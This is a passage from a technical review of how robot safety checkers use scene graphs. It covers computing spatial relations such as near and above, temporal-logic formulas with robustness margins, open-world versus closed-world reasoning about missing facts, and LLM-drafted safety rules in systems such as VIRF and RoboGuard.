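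Jaber and colleagues also recorded 257 episodes with a real arm and used gemini-3.1-pro to generate the scene graphs. These graphs have no reference labels, so nobody can score them yet. According to *RGraph-Eval* (2026), datasets that pair robot manipulation with scene-graph annotations are still relatively scarce.

Another experiment added correct relations from the simulator to the text instructions of two VLAs. One policy's success rate rose from 46% to 76% on one task and fell from 44% to 24% on another, while most results didn't change. Correct relations therefore don't reliably improve a policy that receives them as extra text. A separate checker can apply them the same way every time.

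MomaGraph-R1 came last even though its developers built it to produce scene graphs. *How Well Do Vision-Language Scene Graphs Serve as Memory* (Pandey, Garg and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same model's graphs of simulated houses contained 24.1% of the visible object types and 1.1% of the relations. Missing objects explain much of the shortfall in relations. If the model missed objects independently, both objects in a relation would be present only about 5.8% of the time (0.241 × 0.241). The original prompt also asked for a narrow set of objects. A broader prompt and sharper images raised object recall to about 50%, but three quarters of pairs would still be incomplete if the misses were independent.

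### Computing the relation when a rule needs it

A safety checker can compute the relations it needs instead of relying on the edges already in the graph. For the cup rule, it can find every object that contains liquid and every electronic device, then compute the gap between each container and each device. If the 20 objects include three containers of liquid and four electronic devices, the rule concerns 3 × 4 = 12 pairs, or only four if the arm is holding one of the containers. Including five more containers whose contents are unknown raises the 12 pairs to 32. Computing the gaps between all 190 pairs would also take very little time, but each extra pair is another chance of a false alarm.

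Rotondi and colleagues recommend generating or refining relations on demand, because the number of possible relations grows quickly and many matter only for particular tasks. Du and colleagues already do this for distances. Their software builds the graph once, and a program calculates a distance from the stored boxes when a question requires it. How a rule defines "near" or "above" is a separate choice, but both can use the same stored boxes.

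Computing relations on demand also avoids outdated edges. If the arm moves at 10 cm a second and the graph stores "next to, 0.11 m", the stored distance is wrong by a centimetre after a tenth of a second. A program that recomputes the distance at every control step uses the latest positions.

Relations such as "plugged into" still require a model or a stored record. Rotondi and colleagues give the example of a light switch, whose appearance provides little evidence about which lamp it controls. The rule can reduce the work here too, because the checker can query four specific pairs instead of requesting a description of the whole room.

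In *ESCA*, Huang, Sethi and colleagues (2025) trained a model on more than 87,000 videos to generate scene graphs. For a given pair of objects, *ESCA* compares a relation with an explicit "no relation" option and returns a probability. An engineer can then set a low threshold for dangerous relations. For example, the arm could stop if there is a 30% chance that a wet cable is plugged in.

*Triplet2Track* (2026) uses a VLM to detect relations between two objects, considering only those that are possible for that pair. This detector has high recall, and a more precise check then removes its false positives. This suits the paper's purpose of tracking progress through a long task. A safety checker would need to apply the second step more cautiously, because it could remove a real hazard that the detector had found.

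### Which information a graph can lose

Robots often simplify their graphs because planning over a whole building is slow. In *An Information-Space Perspective to Scene Graph Sufficiency for Robotic Task Planning* (September 2026), Sakçak and Verdoja worked out when a smaller graph still contains enough information for a task.

They treat each possible scene graph as a state of the world and write f(G, u) for the graph that results when the robot takes action u in graph G. A function κ maps every full graph to a smaller one, and it can map several full graphs to the same small graph. The small graphs are sufficient for planning if they meet two conditions.

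Each robot action must have a definite result in the small graphs. If two graphs G and H simplify to the same small graph, then taking the same action in both must lead to graphs that also simplify to the same small graph. Formally, if κ(G) = κ(H), then κ(f(G, u)) = κ(f(H, u)) for every action u.

Success and failure must also remain distinguishable in the small graphs. Sakçak and Verdoja define a task as a set T of acceptable histories, where a history is a sequence of graphs and actions. If c is the function that simplifies a whole history, c⁻¹(c(T)) must equal T, which means no acceptable history looks the same as an unacceptable one after simplification.

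They prove that when both conditions hold, any plan that achieves the task in the small graphs also achieves it in the full ones. In their example, a robot must bring a mug to a desk in a building divided into six places. The mug starts in place 1, the desk and the robot are in place 6, and the robot must never enter place 4.

| Simplification | Result | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the desk | The planner can't tell whether the mug is on the desk | No |
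| Merge all six places | The planner can't tell whether the robot is close enough to pick up the mug | No |
| Merge places 2, 3, 4 and 5 | The planner can't tell whether a route enters place 4 | No |
| Merge places 2, 3 and 5 | The graph keeps everything the task needs | Yes |

Merging places 2 to 5 keeps enough information to deliver the mug but loses the safety rule. A planner could then find a route that looks valid but goes through the forbidden place.

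The scene graphs in the paper record only which place an object is in, which places adjoin, and what is carrying what. They have no "near" relation, and the simplifications remove or merge nodes, not individual edges. But the basic proof applies to any function κ, so it can be extended to the cup. Suppose the arm could carry the cup past the laptop at either 11 cm or 2 cm. With d = 0.10 m, the first motion obeys the cup rule and the second breaks it. If the graph contains only object names and overlap edges, both motions produce the same history, so no planner can use the graph to guarantee that the arm obeys the rule.

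If the nodes keep their boxes, the two histories differ, and a program can recover both gaps. Deleting an edge is therefore harmless when a program can recompute it from the remaining data. Deleting the laptop's node, or replacing its position with "on the table", loses information needed to check the rule. *ConceptGraphs* stores each object's location, so its spanning tree is a problem only for a checker that reads the edges instead of computing distances from the nodes.

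The result also depends on including the safety rule in the task. If the task is only "take the cup to the sink", a planner can remove the laptop and still meet both conditions. This could easily happen in systems that ask a language model which objects are relevant to an instruction. Sakçak and Verdoja suggest testing a simplification by searching for counterexamples, which are pairs of full histories that the simplification makes identical although only one achieves the task. An engineer could run that search with the cup rule included.

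The proof assumes that every action has a predictable result and that the robot plans the whole sequence in advance. It also guarantees plans only relative to the full graph, including any perception errors in it.

Pandey and colleagues observed a similar loss of information in practice when they renamed some object types in their graphs and dropped 25 that the model often got wrong. The F1 score for objects rose from 48.8 to 56.3, but the share of questions that a fixed set of rules could answer from the graph fell from 36.2% to 35.2%. For questions about which of two objects the robot saw first, the share fell from 46.6% to 32.9%, because the cleanup had removed objects that the questions were about. Dropping only nine types brought that share back up to 42.5%. A graph can therefore become more accurate on average and still lose an object that a rule needs.

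### Why edge scores don't count missed hazards

Researchers rarely compare whole graphs, partly because an exact comparison takes a lot of computation and partly because people disagree about which relations belong in a graph. According to Rotondi and colleagues, researchers usually score triplets instead. Predicate accuracy measures how often a system chooses the right relation for a pair of objects, and triplet accuracy also requires the right objects. Recall at k is the share of annotated relations that appear among a system's k highest-ranked answers.

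Scoring rules vary between studies. In *OP3DSG* (2026), a node counts as found if it overlaps the real object at all and the right label is among the k labels closest to the predicted one. A triplet counts if both nodes pass this test and the relation's wording is close enough to the correct wording. This is reasonable for scoring open-ended language but too lenient for a safety rule. With k = 5, a node can pass when "laptop" is only the fifth-closest label to the predicted one, but the checker uses only the predicted label. A node that barely overlaps the real laptop could also put the laptop's edge several centimetres out of place.

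Recall at k also gives every annotated relation the same weight. Suppose a test set has 1,000 relations, and ten of them describe a liquid close to electronics. A system that finds 950 relations, including four of those ten, has a recall of 0.95 but misses 60% of the hazards. Some studies report mean recall, which averages recall across the kinds of relation so that common ones such as "on" don't dominate. But a book near a lamp still counts as much as water near a laptop, because both relations are "near".

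Missing annotations hide further errors. If annotators never recorded that a cup was near a laptop, a system is not penalized for missing that relation and may even lose precision by reporting it. *RelWitness* (2026) aims to add reliable training labels for relations that existing 3D datasets leave out.

The question-answering test by Pandey and colleagues comes closer to what a safety checker needs, because it measures whether a graph contains enough information for a particular use. A safety version could apply the cup rule to both the predicted graph and the true one, then count the violations that appear only in the true graph. This would directly measure misses, including those caused by missing nodes, wrong attributes and discarded edges. The test scenes would need to contain many real violations and come with accurate measurements of the gaps in them.

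## Writing a safety rule as a formula over the graph

To count violations of the cup rule, a program needs a version in which every word has an exact test. The version below sets the distance at 0.15 m. It also drops the condition that the gripper must be holding the container, so it covers every cup, glass and bottle in the graph:

for all x and y: ContainsLiquid(x) and Electronic(y) → not Near(x, y)

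Near(x, y) is true when the gap between x and y is less than 0.15 m.

The example scene has four objects (gripper, cup, laptop and table), so there are 16 ways to fill in x and y. The left side of the arrow is false in 15 of them, so the rule holds. The remaining case is x = cup and y = laptop. The cup contains liquid, the laptop is electronic, and they are 0.11 m apart, which is less than the required 0.15 m, so this pair violates the rule.

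The 16 cases include each object paired with itself. An electric kettle would therefore break the rule whenever it had water in it, because it contains liquid, is electronic and is at zero distance from itself. The formula needs the condition x ≠ y to prevent this. Few people would think to add it, because "keep liquids away from electronics" already implies two separate objects.

The predicates ContainsLiquid and Electronic come from node attributes, while predicates about contact can come from the graph's edges. *Decompose and Reorganize* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) converts a new edge from a gripper to an object into the predicate AtGrasp, and negates it when the edge disappears. It converts an edge from a supporting surface into On in the same way. Near doesn't involve contact, so the program has to compute it from the objects' shapes.

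### Near and Above

Luo, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable SpaTiaL*, define the distance between two shapes A and B as

dist(A, B) = the minimum of ‖u − v‖ over all points u in A and v in B

SpaTiaL (Spatio-Temporal Logic) is a language for robot tasks that combines geometric predicates with operators for time. It defines the distance between two objects as the length of the shortest straight line from one to the other. Some published definitions instead use the distance between centres, which is simpler to compute. For example, *NL2SpaTiaL* (Luo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the predicate closeTo with the distance between two objects' positions.

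The choice matters a great deal for large objects. In the table, the laptop is 0.22 m deep and 0.32 m wide, the cup is 0.08 m across, and all distances are measured in plan view. The right answer is "near" in the first three rows and "not near" in the last.

| Position of the cup | Gap | Distance between centres | Test: centres under 0.15 m apart | Test: centres under 0.30 m apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
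| In front of the laptop, as in the running scene | 0.11 m | 0.26 m | Miss | Correct |
| Touching the laptop's front edge | 0 m | 0.15 m | Miss | Correct |
| To the side of the laptop | 0.12 m | 0.32 m | Miss | Miss |
| Beside a phone 0.08 m wide | 0.16 m | 0.24 m | Correct | False alarm |

With a centre-distance threshold of 0.15 m, the cup can touch the front of the laptop without counting as near. A larger threshold corrects the error at the front but leaves one at the side and causes a false alarm for the phone. No single threshold works, because the right value depends on the sizes of both objects and the direction between them.

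Someone writing a rule could easily end up using the distance between objects' centres by accident. *Structured Interfaces for Automated Reasoning with 3D Scene Graphs* (Ray, Arkin and colleagues, 2025) puts a scene graph in a database that a language model can search with Cypher, a query language for graphs. Cypher has operations for the distance between two points and for whether a point lies inside a box. Point distances are good enough for one of the paper's examples, fetching supplies from a nearby truck, but a bag leaning against the bumper of a six-metre truck is about three metres from the truck's centre. The object nodes also store bounding boxes, which a safety rule could use to compute the gap between objects.

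Near isn't enough by itself. If the arm carries the cup 0.20 m above the keyboard, the shortest distance between cup and laptop is 0.20 m and the rule holds, although any spill would land on the keys. The rule needs a second predicate:

for all x ≠ y: ContainsLiquid(x) and Electronic(y) → not Near(x, y) and not Above(x, y)

Luo and colleagues define Above by height alone, so one object is above another if its lowest point is higher than the other's highest point by a set amount. This makes a vase on a shelf across the room above the laptop. For spills, Above(x, y) should also require the two outlines to overlap in plan view. When centred at x = 0.45 m, the cup covers 0.41 to 0.49 m and the laptop covers 0.40 to 0.62 m, so they overlap. In the running scene, the cup ends at 0.29 m, short of the laptop, so Above is false however high the arm lifts it.

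Water leaves a moving cup at an angle, so the rule's author may want to enlarge the laptop's outline before testing for overlap. Brunke and colleagues use curved keep-out regions for a similar purpose. Under this definition, a glass on the floor upstairs is also above the laptop, unless the rule requires both objects to be in the same room. If an open laptop's node has only one bounding box, the top of the box is the top of the screen, so a cup held low over the keyboard is inside the box rather than above it. Near still catches this violation because the distance is zero.

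Fixed thresholds of about this size are already in use. *Agentic RAG-VLM* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a scene graph to adjust how a simulated arm grasps objects, based on neighbours within 0.15 m of the target. If a fragile neighbour is within 0.10 m, the arm grips with 80% of the planned force, approaches from 30 mm higher and keeps to the side away from the fragile object. Nodes also store whether a container is filled, and if it is, the arm approaches slowly and vertically to avoid spilling. Each node has a position but no outline, so the distances are probably measured between positions. If so, the laptop in the running scene would be 0.26 m from the cup and wouldn't count as a neighbour.

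The system in *Bridging Task Planning and Execution for Language-Conditioned Bimanual Manipulation* compares the distance between the facing sides of two objects with a threshold derived from the shape of the robot's hand. This threshold has a clear physical basis because the hand either fits into the space or doesn't. The 0.15 m in the cup rule, however, is a guess that someone has to make about how far water splashes.

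### From true or false to a margin

A true-or-false answer doesn't distinguish a cup 14 cm from the laptop from a cup that is touching it. Subtracting the threshold from the gap gives a margin, which papers on temporal logic usually call robustness. For the running scene it is

0.11 − 0.15 = −0.04 m

The minus sign means the cup breaks the rule, and the size means that moving the cup back 4 cm would correct the violation.

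A whole formula gets its margin from the margins of its parts:

| Formula | Margin |
|---|---|
| not A | The margin of A with its sign reversed |
| A and B | The smaller of the two margins |
| A or B | The larger of the two margins |
| A → B | The larger of B's margin and A's margin with its sign reversed |
| For all x, A(x) | The smallest margin over all objects |
| There exists an x with A(x) | The largest margin over all objects |

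The margin of an "and" is the minimum of its parts' margins, because a combined requirement is only as safe as its weakest part. The margin of an "or" is the maximum, because only one part needs to hold. "For all" is an "and" over every object in the graph, and "there exists" is an "or" over the same objects.

Attributes such as ContainsLiquid have no natural distance from being true. A simple solution is to give them a margin of +∞ when true and −∞ when false. For the cup and the laptop, the margin of the implication is then the largest of −∞, −∞ and −0.04, which is −0.04. For a dry sponge, the negated margin of ContainsLiquid is +∞, so the rule holds by an infinite margin at any distance.

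A second device, a phone, is now on the other side of the cup, with its nearest edge at x = 0.03 m. The cup's left side is at 0.21 m, so the gap to the phone is 0.18 m and the margin is +0.03 m. Considering only Near, the rule's margin is the smaller of −0.04 and +0.03, which is −0.04 m. The margin of "there exists a device near the cup" is the larger of +0.04 and −0.03, so that statement is true by 0.04 m. Its negation is false by 0.04 m, which matches the rule's margin.

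If the arm moves the cup 5 cm away from the laptop, the laptop's margin rises to +0.01 m, but the phone's falls to −0.02 m, so the phone's margin now determines the result. The best position is halfway, at x = 0.215 m, where both gaps are 0.145 m and the margin is −0.005 m. No position on this line satisfies the rule, because a cup 0.08 m wide needs 0.38 m between the two devices and they are only 0.37 m apart. The arm has to take another route, and a program can work that out from the margins before the arm moves.

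Taking the minimum also discards information. Suppose someone has left a glass of water 0.05 m from the laptop. The glass has a margin of −0.10 m, and so does the whole rule. The arm can bring its own cup to within 0.06 m of the laptop without changing the rule's margin. Restoring the condition Held(x) solves this by limiting the rule to what the robot is carrying, but then the robot breaks no rule if it pushes the glass into the laptop with its forearm. It is better to keep the margin of every pair, so that a new violation is visible beside an old one.

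Margins in different units are also hard to compare. SpaTiaL measures the difference between an object's direction and a target direction as ½‖u − v‖², where u and v are unit vectors. This equals 1 − cos θ for a tilt of θ, so a cup that may tilt by up to 20° has a limit of 0.060. Suppose the cup is tilted by 15° and is 0.20 m from the laptop, where the required gap is 0.15 m. The tilt has a margin of 0.026 and the gap has a margin of 0.05 m, so taking the minimum makes the tilt the greater concern. Dividing each margin by its limit gives 0.43 for the tilt and 0.33 for the gap, which makes the gap the greater concern. Scaling doesn't change whether a rule holds, but it can change which problem a robot tries to fix first.

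Exact minimums are also awkward for software that improves a motion in small steps, because only the worst pair affects the result. Luo and colleagues replace the maximum with a smooth version,

smooth max = τ log(exp(x₁/τ) + exp(x₂/τ) + …)

and get the smooth minimum by reversing the signs before and after. The number τ sets the amount of smoothing, and the result approaches the exact one as τ shrinks. With τ = 0.05, the smooth minimum of −0.04 and +0.03 is −0.051, which errs on the side of caution. The smooth maximum errs the other way. If two alternatives both fail by 0.02, it returns about +0.015, so an "or" appears to hold when neither part does. A planner can search with the smooth version, but a checker should recompute the exact margin afterwards.

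### Rules about time

The formula so far describes a single moment. Linear temporal logic (LTL) extends it to a sequence of moments with operators such as G ("always"), F ("eventually") and U ("until"). Signal temporal logic (STL) adds time limits and works on measured quantities, so each formula has a margin by which it is satisfied or violated.

| Requirement | Logic | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| The cup is never near the laptop | LTL | G not Near(cup, laptop) |
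| The cup stays upright until it is above the sink | LTL | Upright(cup) U Above(cup, sink) |
| Whenever the cup comes near the laptop, it is clear again within 5 seconds | STL | G (Near(cup, laptop) → F[0,5] not Near(cup, laptop)) |

"Always" takes the smallest margin over time, and "eventually" takes the largest margin within its time window. Suppose the gap, measured once a second, is 0.21, 0.16, 0.11, 0.13 and 0.17 m, and then stays at 0.17 m. The margins are +0.06, +0.01, −0.04, −0.02 and +0.02 m. Under the "never" rule, the lowest margin counts, so the motion fails by 0.04 m. For the 5-second rule, a program finds the largest margin in the five seconds after each moment, then takes the lowest of these, which is +0.02 m, so the same motion passes. A rule with a recovery time suits harm that builds up slowly, such as heat damage to a plastic bowl beside a hot pan. It is a poor choice for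 water, since a spill can happen in the first second.

These results cover only the moments at which the program measured the gap. A cup that moves at 10 cm a second travels 10 cm between measurements a second apart. It could go from a gap of 0.16 m to one of 0.11 m and back, and both measurements would give 0.16 m although the cup had broken the rule by 4 cm in between. At the 45 updates a second of Brunke and colleagues' filter, it travels about 2 mm. Time limits can also depend on the measuring rate. One example in Luo and colleagues' 2025 paper requires a red block to stay above a blue one and touch a green one from step 5 to step 20:

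G[5,20] (Above(red, blue) and Touch(red, green))

If a rule measures time in steps like this, five seconds is 225 steps at 45 updates a second, and the rule's author has to change the number whenever the update rate changes. Luo and colleagues test the motions a VLA proposes against such formulas and reject those that fail.

The standard "until" operator requires its second condition to eventually become true. If a cup must stay upright until it reaches the sink, and the arm stops halfway for good because a child reaches across the table, the robot breaks the rule even though it kept the cup upright. A weaker form, "weak until", is also satisfied if the cup stays upright forever without reaching the sink.

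*Optimal Scene Graph Planning with Large Language Model Guidance* (Dai, Asgharivaskasi et al., 2023) applies LTL directly to a scene graph. Its planner finds the optimal route through a building for an instruction such as "reach the oven in the kitchen". A basic statement is true when the robot is at a place with a given attribute, such as being in the kitchen or next to the oven. Such statements work for navigation, but the cup rule relates two objects other than the robot, so its statements would have to describe the cup's position rather than the robot's.

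Their planner also accepts only co-safe formulas, which a finite path can satisfy once and for all. "Reach the oven" is co-safe, because the robot has succeeded once it arrives. "Never go near the laptop" isn't, since a violation remains possible as long as the robot keeps moving. The author can get around this by giving the rule an end:

(not Near(cup, laptop)) U Above(cup, sink)

Standard software converts such a formula into an automaton, a small machine that can change state after each step of the path. The automaton for this formula has three states, "carrying", "done" and "failed". It starts in "carrying" and stays there while both predicates are false. If the cup gets above the sink, the state changes to "done". If the cup comes near the laptop first, the state changes permanently to "failed". The planner looks for a path that ends in "done", so it rejects any route that passes too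 close to the laptop before reaching the sink.

Other logics build the graph into the language. *Specification mining and automated task planning for autonomous robots* (2020) has operators for a node's parent, children and neighbours, with "all" and "at least one" versions. A rule writer could use them to write "no neighbour of this cup is electronic" without naming any objects. The paper defines directions by comparing the intervals that two objects occupy along each axis, and the same comparison would work for the plan-view test in Above. It doesn't allow time operators inside the description of an object, because cups aren't expected to turn into bowls. This is reasonable for an object's class, but a cup's contents can change.

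"Graph" doesn't always mean a scene graph in this field. *An Algebraic Framework for Quantitative Semantics of Spatio-Temporal Logic with Graph Operators* (2026) cites STL-GO, a logic for distributed systems with several networks linking their members, and SaSTL, a logic for monitoring smart cities.

### When a fact is missing

All these margins depend on the program having a value for every predicate. Suppose the gripper holds an opaque mug 0.11 m from the laptop, and the graph has no entry for the mug's contents.

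Under a closed-world reading, any fact missing from the graph counts as false. The program therefore treats "liquid unknown" as "no liquid", and the rule holds. Similarly, an ordinary database search for every container of liquid near an electronic device will miss the mug, because no one has recorded that it contains liquid.

Under an open-world reading, a missing fact may be true or false, so the program has to consider both possibilities. If the mug contains liquid, the robot is breaking the rule, and if it doesn't, the rule holds. Since the answers differ, the result is "unknown".

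| Entry for the mug's contents | Gap to the laptop | Closed-world result | Open-world result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid | 0.11 m | Broken | Broken |
| Empty | 0.11 m | Holds | Holds |
| None | 0.11 m | Holds | Unknown |
| None | 0.20 m | Holds | Holds |

In the last row, the mug is far enough away for the rule to hold whatever is in it. An open-world checker therefore has to stop only when a mug's unknown contents would change the result. The same applies to margins. At 0.11 m, the margin could be −0.04 m (liquid) or +∞ (no liquid), so its sign is uncertain. At 0.20 m, it could be +0.05 m or +∞, so it is positive either way.

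Wu and colleagues' safety checker uses OWL 2, a standard language for defining categories and the relations between them. OWL 2 is based on description logic, which uses the open-world reading. In OWL 2, the cup rule becomes a definition of an unsafe container as anything that contains liquid and is near at least one electronic object. A program called a reasoner then works out which objects fit the definition. Wu and colleagues similarly define unsafe proximity as any situation where a person is near an active machine. They considered SWRL, a language of if-then rules, but preferred definitions because these state both the necessary and the sufficient conditions for belonging to a category.

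OWL 2 has no arithmetic for calculating a gap from two positions, so a separate program has to calculate it, compare it with 0.15 m and record "near" or "not near". The program must record "not near" explicitly, because the reasoner treats a missing "near" as undecided too. This step discards the distance, so the reasoner can return "unknown" but not a margin of −0.04 m. An engineer who wants both can run the geometry and the time operators in something like STL and use the reasoner for the attributes.

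"For all" is also hard to establish. Under a strict open-world reading, the room might always contain another electronic device that isn't in the graph, so no program could confirm that the cup is away from all of them. To return "safe", a checker must assume that its list of objects is complete. *Specification mining and automated task planning for autonomous robots* explicitly assumes that the only objects are those that already have symbols. Wu and colleagues' checker presumably relies on something similar whenever it approves a plan. Because of this assumption, even an open-world checker can't account for a laptop that has no node.

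When a check returns "unknown", the robot can ask a person, as Wu and colleagues' system does, or look again, as the two-armed robot in *Bridging Task Planning and Execution for Language-Conditioned Bimanual Manipulation* does. In that second system, a VLM marks each condition for an action as satisfied, uncertain or violated, and the whole set gets the worst mark, much as "and" takes the smallest margin. If the worst mark is "uncertain", the robot rebuilds its scene graph and repeats the test. After a limited number of attempts, it treats the uncertainty as a failure and looks for a way to recover. For the mug, the second look should come from above the rim. The robot could also assume that the mug is full and take the longer route, which takes a few seconds more but doesn't interrupt anyone.

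### Amounts, likelihood and exceptions

ContainsLiquid is true of both a full jug and a cup with a few drops left in it. An author can replace it with a measured amount, such as Volume(x) > 20 ml, which STL can handle as easily as a distance. The robot then has to estimate the volume, which is harder than deciding whether there is any liquid. A rule such as "no more than half a litre of liquid within a metre of the laptop" also requires adding up the volumes in several containers, which "for all" and "there exists" can't do. SaSTL, the smart-city logic, has operators that combine values over an area, and a household version could use the same approach.

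The margin also doesn't measure how likely a spill is. A cup filled to the brim and a bottle with a loose cap get the same −0.04 m at the same distance, whether the arm is moving slowly or quickly. The threshold can account for speed. Tumova, a roboticist at KTH in Stockholm, gives a driving example in which the safe distance between two cars depends on their speeds. For the cup, the threshold could be 0.10 m plus the distance the cup travels in half a second. That gives 0.15 m at 10 cm a second and 0.25 m at 30 cm a second, while a stationary cup could stay where it is.

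Probability has to be calculated separately. In Tumova's example, a severity function is zero while the safety rule holds and depends on the size of the violation when it doesn't, and the risk is the expected severity. If the severity is the depth of the violation, and there is a 30% chance that the cup is 4 cm too close and otherwise the rule holds, the risk is 0.3 × 0.04 m = 0.012 m. The formula defines what counts as a violation, but the 30% has to come from a model of the robot's sensors and movements. The result measures only the risk of being too close, and estimating how often a cup at that distance spills would require data about spills.

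Exceptions are probably the most awkward of the three. The rule shouldn't apply to a sealed bottle, a waterproof phone or a kettle on its electric base. People also put coffee beside their laptops on purpose and may ask a robot to do the same. An author can add exceptions one at a time:

ContainsLiquid(x) and Electronic(y) and not Sealed(x) and not Waterproof(y) → not Near(x, y)

Each addition requires perception to get another attribute right. If the software wrongly labels a cup "sealed", the rule lets the robot move it anywhere. The formula also can't express "usually", so every exception that nobody thought of causes a false alarm.

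Missing facts affect exceptions differently from the rule's other conditions. If the graph has no entry for Sealed, a closed-world checker treats the bottle as open and applies the rule, which is the cautious choice, but if ContainsLiquid is missing, it treats the bottle as empty and doesn't apply the rule. An author who has to use a closed-world system can make the second case cautious too by replacing ContainsLiquid(x) with "Container(x) and not Empty(x)". A mug with unknown contents then counts as containing liquid until the graph records that it is empty.

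## Where the rules come from and which hazards they miss

Someone has to write the cup rule, choose its distance and think of its exceptions, and a home robot needs many more rules like it. Most recent systems hand part of this work to a language model. They differ mainly in whether a person reviews every rule, a few general principles or nothing before the robot relies on the rules.

### Asking about each pair of objects

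The filter of Brunke and colleagues has no prewritten rules and gets them from GPT-4o. Once the software has the name of the object the arm is holding, it sends GPT-4o a few worked examples, followed by a description of the scene and the names of the held object and one other object. GPT-4o's output specifies which of 12 spatial relations, such as "above", "under" and "around", would be unsafe, whether the arm should be more cautious near the other object, and whether the gripper may rotate freely. For a cup of water and a laptop, the paper's example answers are "above", "caution" and "constrained rotation".

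Those answers don't include "around", so the arm could carry the cup slowly past the laptop with a 1 cm gap, which the cup rule forbids. Both versions are defensible, so the quality of rules is hard to score, because someone first has to decide what the right answers are.

Brunke and colleagues wrote a reference set of more than 50 constraints, including some for objects and scenes they didn't use on the robot. They then compared one prompt that asked for all the constraints at once with separate prompts for each pair. The last three columns of the table apply their results to a hypothetical set of exactly 50 constraints.

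| Prompting | Precision | Recall | Found | Missed | Unneeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt for everything | 29% | 78% | 39 | 11 | about 95 |
| One prompt per pair | 60% | 99% | 49 or 50 | 0 or 1 | about 33 |

Separate prompts probably help because the model has to answer for every object and can't leave one off a list, but they take many more queries. The group's most cluttered scene had 17 objects, and 17 × 12 is 204 questions about spatial relations for each thing the arm picks up. On the robot, the software asks each question several times and takes the majority answer, which removes occasional mistakes but not those the model makes consistently. The 99% may also be too high, since the researchers adjusted the final prompt until its accuracy on their validation data satisfied them.

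At 60% precision, two in five constraints restrict the robot for no reason. An unneeded "above" constraint blocks the column of space over an object up to the limit of the arm's reach, so the arm has to go around. Unneeded caution slows the arm, and an unneeded limit on rotation could stop it from pouring a drink. Several unneeded constraints together may leave the arm no route. Such errors do less harm than a missing constraint, but if the detours are frequent, people may switch the filter off.

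The method also produces separate verdicts, such as that a cup of water above a laptop is unsafe, rather than general rules that people could review in advance. A new object requires new questions.

### Drafting rules from safety documents

Wu and colleagues wanted every rule in VIRF to have a source and human approval. They collected about 40 mostly American documents on kitchen safety from food and fire agencies, insurers, health organisations and others. An expert starts with a question, such as "What are the rules regarding electrical appliances near water?" A search then finds relevant passages, in this case a manual's warning that appliances in contact with tap water can cause electric shocks.

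Gemini 2.5 turns the passage into a draft axiom, a formal statement in OWL 2, and has to cite the exact sentences it used. Software then replaces new terms with existing ones where they match, so "appliance" becomes ElectricalAppliance. It also checks that the draft doesn't contradict the other axioms. Finally, an expert accepts, edits or rejects the draft. When sources conflict, official standards outrank manufacturers' warnings, which outrank general advice.

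Three experts reviewed 124 drafts in two working days, at about 3.5 minutes per axiom. They accepted 63 unchanged, edited 29 and rejected 32, which left 92 axioms. Review was essential because eight of the edits changed what a rule covered, for example by narrowing "liquids" to "flammable liquids", and some of the rejected drafts described hazards that the source text didn't support. These figures measure only the drafts, so they don't show how many hazards in the documents have no axiom because no expert asked about them.

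Approved rules can still be too broad. In the paper's simplified form, one rule flags ammonia near bleach, which would include two closed bottles in a cupboard. Another flags a knife that has touched both raw meat and vegetables, regardless of which it touched first or whether anyone washed it in between.

Wu and colleagues also wrote some rules by hand to cover common sense that safety documents rarely state. They tested the two sources of rules separately and together on 210 simulated kitchen tasks, using the hand-corrected scene graphs.

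| Rules | Plans with an unsafe action | Unsafe tasks accepted | Safe tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| From documents only | 11.0% | 31.9% | 15.5% |
| Handwritten only | 1.0% | 19.5% | 23.7% |
| Both | 0% | 12.1% | 20.2% |

Without any rules, the same planner produced unsafe actions in 11.9% of its plans, so the document rules alone made almost no difference on this measure. The paper's appendix suggests why. The first four handwritten rules classify every act of throwing, dropping, breaking or dirtying something as dangerous, and by the group's count those four verbs trigger about 45% of the hazards in the test tasks. Kitchen safety advice probably leaves out such rules because it is written for people who don't want to break things.

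Wu and colleagues conclude that documents lack the tacit common sense a robot needs. That seems right, but four bans on whole types of action are a crude substitute for it, because they would also stop a robot from dropping a teabag into a bin.

Many of the other handwritten rules are very specific, such as those against an egg in a drawer or a tomato in a running coffee machine. These two look like responses to particular test tasks, although the paper describes the set as general and not fitted to the benchmark. Others are too broad, including one against any mug in a microwave, even if the microwave is off, and one against any kettle on a burner. Rules like these may explain why the handwritten set refused more safe tasks than the document set did. The set's size is unclear. One passage mentions 13 handwritten rules and nine core rules about actions, while the full list has "30" in its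 heading but 23 entries. None of the 23 would stop an arm from carrying a cup of water past a laptop. The closest one flags pouring onto targets such as electronic devices.

The drop from 1.0% to 0% is about two plans if all 210 tasks are counted. The documents' contribution is clearer in the share of unsafe tasks the system accepted, which fell from 19.5% to 12.1% when the document rules were added to the handwritten ones. Differences of a few points may be partly chance, though. The share of safe tasks refused also fell, from 23.7% to 20.2%, even though extra rules can only make a checker reject more plans. That change must have come from the planner, which either used the extra feedback well or happened to do better in that run.

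### Making general rules specific to a scene

A person can also write a few general rules and have a model interpret them for a particular place. Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, gave RoboGuard three such rules: respect privacy, don't physically harm anyone, and avoid potentially hazardous areas. GPT-4o converts them into LTL formulas. This copy of GPT-4o never receives the user's instructions, so a malicious user can't use them to make it drop a rule.

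The model's input consists of the three rules, a description of the robot's functions and a scene graph in text form. The graph has nodes for regions and objects, and its edges record which regions connect and from which region the robot can reach each object. The basic statements in the formulas combine a function with an item in the graph. A robot that can only move, in a building with two regions, has two of them: goto(region_1) and goto(region_2). If region_2 contained a chemical spill, the rule about hazardous areas could become

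G not goto(region_2)

The model applies the rules one after another, writing out its reasoning as it goes. The software then joins the resulting formulas with "and". When the researchers removed the written reasoning, the model left out some formulas and got others wrong.

The resulting rules didn't block safe plans. The robot's planner succeeded at all ten safe tasks with and without RoboGuard, both in simulation and on a real wheeled robot. But the tasks involved finding objects and inspecting harmless areas, so they barely test whether the rules are too strict. Fetching something from beside a spill would be a better test.

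Ravichandran and colleagues found that the model tended to miss formulas when a requirement was complex, for instance because it involved time, or when an object's danger depended on its use, as with a hammer, which is both a tool and a possible weapon. They don't report what share of the necessary formulas the model found. RoboGuard uses one query for the whole graph and all the rules, which resembles the weaker of the two prompting methods in Brunke and colleagues' work.

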